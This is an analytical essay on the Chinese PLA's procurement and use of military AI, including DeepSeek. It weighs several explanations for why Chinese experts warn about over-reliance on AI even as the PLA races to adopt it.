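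Beijing also wants the PLA to reach a set of goals by its centenary in 2027, to be modernised by 2035 and to be "world-class" by 2049, according to Daily Excelsior's *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US*. These deadlines could unintentionally encourage over-reliance, because a commander who has to show progress by 2027 can easily count the AI systems his headquarters has installed but would struggle to show that his staff know when to doubt them.

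Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the CMC, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", as a driver passes the car in front on a bend. If AI changes warfare enough, America's lead in aircraft carriers and combat experience will count for less. This is an argument for moving quickly, because the opportunity is temporary.

### What the PLA tries to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 unclassified tender documents on AI that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The study used keywords and a language model to select them, and defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data collection and virtual reality. The same system can appear in more than one document, since the PLA may announce that it intends to buy something and later publish a tender for it.

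Several tenders were for the kind of software that worries Chinese experts. One PLA unit wanted a system to predict "the future direction" of certain events, and another wanted software to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Units also asked for software to find and track ships, submarines and satellites, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

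Probasco and colleagues do not say what share of the tenders was for decision support. They thought a count could mislead, because some documents gave too little detail to classify and others covered several tasks. They also could not tell whether the tenders had led to working systems. Outsiders will find it hard to check their examples, because the documents are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually.

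Many of the event-forecasting tools would draw on news and social media. If Washington announced a routine visit by an aircraft carrier and 3,000 websites copied the story, an analyst would recognise a single report, but software that counts mentions might predict a crisis. Probasco and colleagues think the United States may need new ways to send signals if Beijing comes to rely on such tools.

The contracts were mostly small. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership.

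The known AI contracts are worth about $268 million a year, which would be roughly a tenth of one per cent of China's 2026 defence budget of $277 billion (Asia Society, *China 5*, 2026). The true share must be higher, because the PLA does not publish its classified contracts and a quarter of the public notices gave no value. Purchases are growing, though. The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent, which does not match their own counts).

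Many tenders gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Because the budgets were so small, Probasco and colleagues think most were for prototypes or trial purchases. A few awards directly concerned decision-making. The company iFlytek Digital won a contract for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", and Northwestern Polytechnical University received about $167,000 to develop an "intelligent decision control system" that combines people and machines.

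### DeepSeek in the PLA

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes some of its language models for anyone to download. This suits the PLA, which can run them on its own computers without an internet connection. On 23 March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA had begun using the models in non-combat roles and was exploring their use in combat, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Recorded Future judged in June 2025 that the PLA was "likely" using them for intelligence work.

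In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. In an October 2025 investigation, Reuters saw a dozen such tenders and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a tender for a DeepSeek system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. They say their documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

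| Kind of evidence | Example | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | In August 2025 a unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract | iFlytek Digital's decision-support system | Whether it worked, and who uses it |
| Research claim | A university's DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds | Whether the assessments were any good |
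| Exhibited product | The arms maker Norinco's P60, a self-driving support vehicle powered by DeepSeek | Whether combat units have it |
| Reported use | DeepSeek in non-combat roles | How widely, and for which decisions |

None of this shows that a PLA commander has used DeepSeek to make an operational decision. RAND's 2026 study also found no concrete examples of the PLA using AI to speed up its decision loop, though the study's sources ended in July 2025.

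Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that human planners would need 48 hours to do what their system did in 48 seconds. The output of a system that fast would be difficult to check. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 10,000 scenarios would need almost seven days without sleep. He could check a sample, but the headquarters would rely on the software for the rest.

### An engineering agenda

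Bresnick comes closest to explaining the warnings as a list of engineering problems to solve, since he treats the experts' recommendations as a guide to where the PLA needs to improve. If he is right, we would expect experts who raise concerns to also propose fixes, and the PLA to be trying to buy some of them.

The PLA is trying to buy technology that addresses several of these concerns. Chinese engineers complained that equipment often could not combine data from different platforms, and PLA units issued many tenders for software that merges data from several sensors. Chinese experts worried about deepfakes, and one tender specified four detection models and three sets of test data. Experts also wanted better testing, and a subsidiary of the state aerospace company CASC won a contract to develop measures for verifying how well a drone's sensors perform.

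The DeepSeek literature follows the same pattern. Li Wei and three colleagues at NUDT wrote a 2025 paper on how DeepSeek could improve military command. Cheung and Lau cite it for the claim that training the model uses about 40 per cent less energy than training comparable American systems, and for a set of safeguards, including verification and a way to trace the model's output. Li and colleagues evidently see safeguards as part of the case for adoption.

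Explainability, the most common concern about trustworthy AI in Bresnick's survey, fits less well. Probasco and colleagues mention no tender for software that explains its recommendations, though they were summarising thousands of documents and may have left such tenders out. The PLA may also find it easier to order a better sensor than software that explains itself, because a supplier can promise that a sensor will detect a ship at ten kilometres, while there is no agreed measure of a good explanation.

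The engineering explanation accounts well for complaints about data, testing and enemy deception, but least well for worries about over-reliance, such as Qi Haotian's fear that commanders will be drawn into following the machine's pace. Engineers can reduce false alarms, but officers who see fewer of them may stop checking. The safeguards in the NUDT paper would help to show that nobody had tampered with the model, which might make an officer trust it more when it is wrong for other reasons.

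### Fear of falling behind

Chinese experts may also think that having flawed AI is less dangerous than having no AI in a war against the United States. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng described this pressure in 2018, warning that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe systems. If fear of the United States outweighs the worries, we would expect experts to ask for improvements rather than a halt, and the PLA to put speed ahead of other goals.

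Chinese experts' worries about military AI seem to coexist with a desire to keep up with the United States. Bresnick found that many of them feared the PLA was behind in AI, and Ding and Jiang responded to the dangers of American military AI by urging China to improve its own. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American export restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree" and that his side was determined to narrow the gap. Many of the tenders were aimed at American strengths, especially submarines and satellites.

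The PLA's purchasing rules limit which suppliers it can use, which suggests that speed is not its only priority. Many tenders required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest AI companies. Many others required domestic technology, although PLA units have continued to ask for American chips. The 2026 defence budget rose by 7 per cent, the smallest increase since 2021. That does not suggest panic, though Beijing could still be moving money towards AI within that total.

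The short deadlines could be a sign of haste or of care, and the tender documents would look the same either way. The PLA might buy 100 prototypes for $250,000 each, test them against decoys and jamming, and reject 90. It would then have spent $25 million and learned a lot about which products to distrust. Or it might test them on clear images and send the most impressive one to a fleet headquarters in time for the 2027 centenary.

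Fear of the United States is a good explanation for why so few authors call for a pause, but it doesn't explain why they warn about AI's faults, since an author who only wanted to win the race could have kept quiet.

### The Party's wish for control

Another explanation is that the Party wants the military power AI offers but will not give up control of the machines or the officers who run them. If so, Beijing would welcome software that advises and monitors people but limit software that acts without orders.

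PLA Daily's position that AI should enhance human agency without replacing it is what one would expect, as are Xi's statements about human control. Probasco and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They think the PLA is especially interested in decision support because it does not trust its own officers' judgement.

Distrust of officers also appears in tenders for surveillance systems. One unit wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and another wanted to score people by the risky websites they had registered on. Probasco and colleagues think some of these systems may be meant for PLA personnel, which would mean the PLA is using software to decide which of its own people to trust, but the documents don't make this certain.

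AI can take decisions away from many junior officers and give more power to a few people at the top. A single controller who directs 80 aircraft may be easier for the Party to supervise than 80 pilots. Tenders for drone swarms may therefore be compatible with the Party's desire for control, even though swarms need to act with little human intervention.

The wish for control therefore gives Beijing a reason to keep a person in charge of launching weapons, but also a reason to have officers rely more on software when they make decisions. If superiors bought a system to make up for an officer's poor judgement, he would find it hard to tell them that the system is wrong.

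This explanation works better for official statements than for articles by engineers. A naval engineer who complains about paper records is unlikely to be thinking about the Party's control over the army.

### Restraining rivals

China would benefit if warnings about military AI made the United States more cautious, so the warnings could be meant mainly for rivals. Critics of China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons come close to this view, because they think Beijing's proposed ban would restrict China very little. If the warnings are mainly for rivals, Chinese officials would probably warn loudly about foreign systems and accept few specific limits on their own.

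Some of the worries are compatible with the official push for AI advantage. Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin and the PLA account that verbally attacked Google both criticised American military AI, and Jiang announced no limit for the PLA. China has not supported the American declaration on military AI.

But much of the writing would make poor propaganda. The complaints about missing combat data and weak testing standards, for instance, would show a rival where the PLA is vulnerable. PLA Daily's article about sycophantic models warned Chinese officers about their own tools.

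An official can also believe a warning and hope it restrains an opponent, so motives are hard to separate. A better test is whether Beijing accepts a limit that requires it to give something up. For example, it could promise that no commander will order a strike based on a single AI system's assessment. Until it makes such a promise, it is reasonable to treat its criticism of other countries as partly diplomatic.

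### Institutions that disagree

China's many military institutes, arms makers and universities may hold different opinions. Cheung and Lau make this argument about DeepSeek, reporting that some powerful institutions support its use while others remain sceptical. If so, an author's employer should be a good guide to his opinion, and the PLA's purchases should reflect the views of whichever institutions are winning the argument.

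Chinese experts disagree about DeepSeek's military uses. Experts at NUDT think it could help commanders understand radar and radio activity much faster. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy are more critical, saying that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous vehicles. Cheung and Lau also report that another model, V3, sometimes gives risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Both groups may be right about the uses they have in mind. Unlike a small drone, a command post can house a large computer and has staff with at least some time to question an answer.

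But an expert's employer doesn't reliably predict their opinion. Experts at NUDT have both praised DeepSeek and warned that AI would make crises harder to control. Staff at the Chengdu aircraft institute wrote in support of DeepSeek in 2025, and Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer there, warned in June 2026 about language models inventing facts. Cheung and Lau even cite one 2025 article on drones, by Ma Yuexuan and two co-authors, as a source on both DeepSeek's advantages and its weaknesses.

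Most of the warnings come from people who want the technology, and often from the institutions that are building it. These examples count against a simple division between eager arms makers and cautious scholars. They do not rule out disagreement between rival groups, since an institution with thousands of researchers will contain many opinions.

### Have the warnings changed anything?

Neither the main surveys of Chinese writing nor the procurement studies identify a PLA rule, purchase or exercise that changed because of a published warning. Bresnick says he makes no claim about the influence in the PLA of the writers he studied.

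The closest evidence is that some purchases match earlier complaints. NUDT authors raised the danger of deepfakes in 2021, and PLA units sought software to detect them in 2023 or 2024. The warning came first, but by the time the PLA sought the software, every large military was worried about deepfakes. The PLA was also trying to buy software to make deepfakes, which could have prompted its interest in detecting them.

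An article in PLA Daily is even harder to interpret, because officials may use an authorised warning to announce a policy the leadership has already chosen. If the PLA started teaching officers about sycophantic models next year, the June 2026 article might have caused the change, or the same officials might have planned both.

Any influence the warnings have would probably be slow. The leadership has had to repeat its instructions from one five-year plan to the next, and an engineer has far less authority. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese authorities have issued new regulations to enforce the latest plan. If those rules reward units for adopting AI without requiring them to check it, they will work against the warnings.

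Stronger evidence could appear in ordinary documents. A tender might require a planning system to show the evidence against its recommendation, or to record how long officers take to approve it. An exercise report might describe staff who had to continue after the umpires switched off their software. Probasco and colleagues mention no such requirement, but they largely excluded tenders for education and training, where one might expect efforts to change how officers behave.

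The PLA could also have acted on the experts' warnings in secret. An internal order telling headquarters to confirm AI alerts by telephone, for example, would not appear in a procurement database. Nobody outside the PLA has demonstrated that the warnings had an effect, but the public record can't rule it out.

### The same tension in the United States

The American military also warns about AI while hurrying to adopt it. Washington addressed automation bias in its 2023 declaration, yet Reuters reports that the Pentagon aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025. Officials said the drones were meant to counter China's advantage in numbers, and Chinese experts in turn cite American progress as a reason to move faster.

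The effect of warnings is easier to trace in the United States. Investigators publicly criticised the Patriot crews, and West Point let scholars test its cadets and publish the results. This openness lets outsiders find some of the mistakes and ask what the military did about them, though it does not prove that American commanders use AI more carefully.

The US military and the PLA may also have different reasons for buying decision support. American officers who use Maven want to do the same work with fewer people, while the PLA also hopes to make up for commanders it considers weak.

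*China's Military AI Wish List* also mixes caution with ambition. Probasco and colleagues warn that Chinese over-reliance on decision support could lead to miscalculation, and they want Washington to discuss the danger with Beijing. They also urge the Pentagon to speed up its purchasing in response to the PLA's fast pace and to invest in deceiving Chinese sensors.

Deception could make over-reliance on AI more dangerous, depending on the error it causes in the Chinese software. If American decoys hide a submarine, the software shows an empty sea and an officer who trusts it does nothing. If the decoys imitate a fleet that is about to attack, he may recommend a strike.
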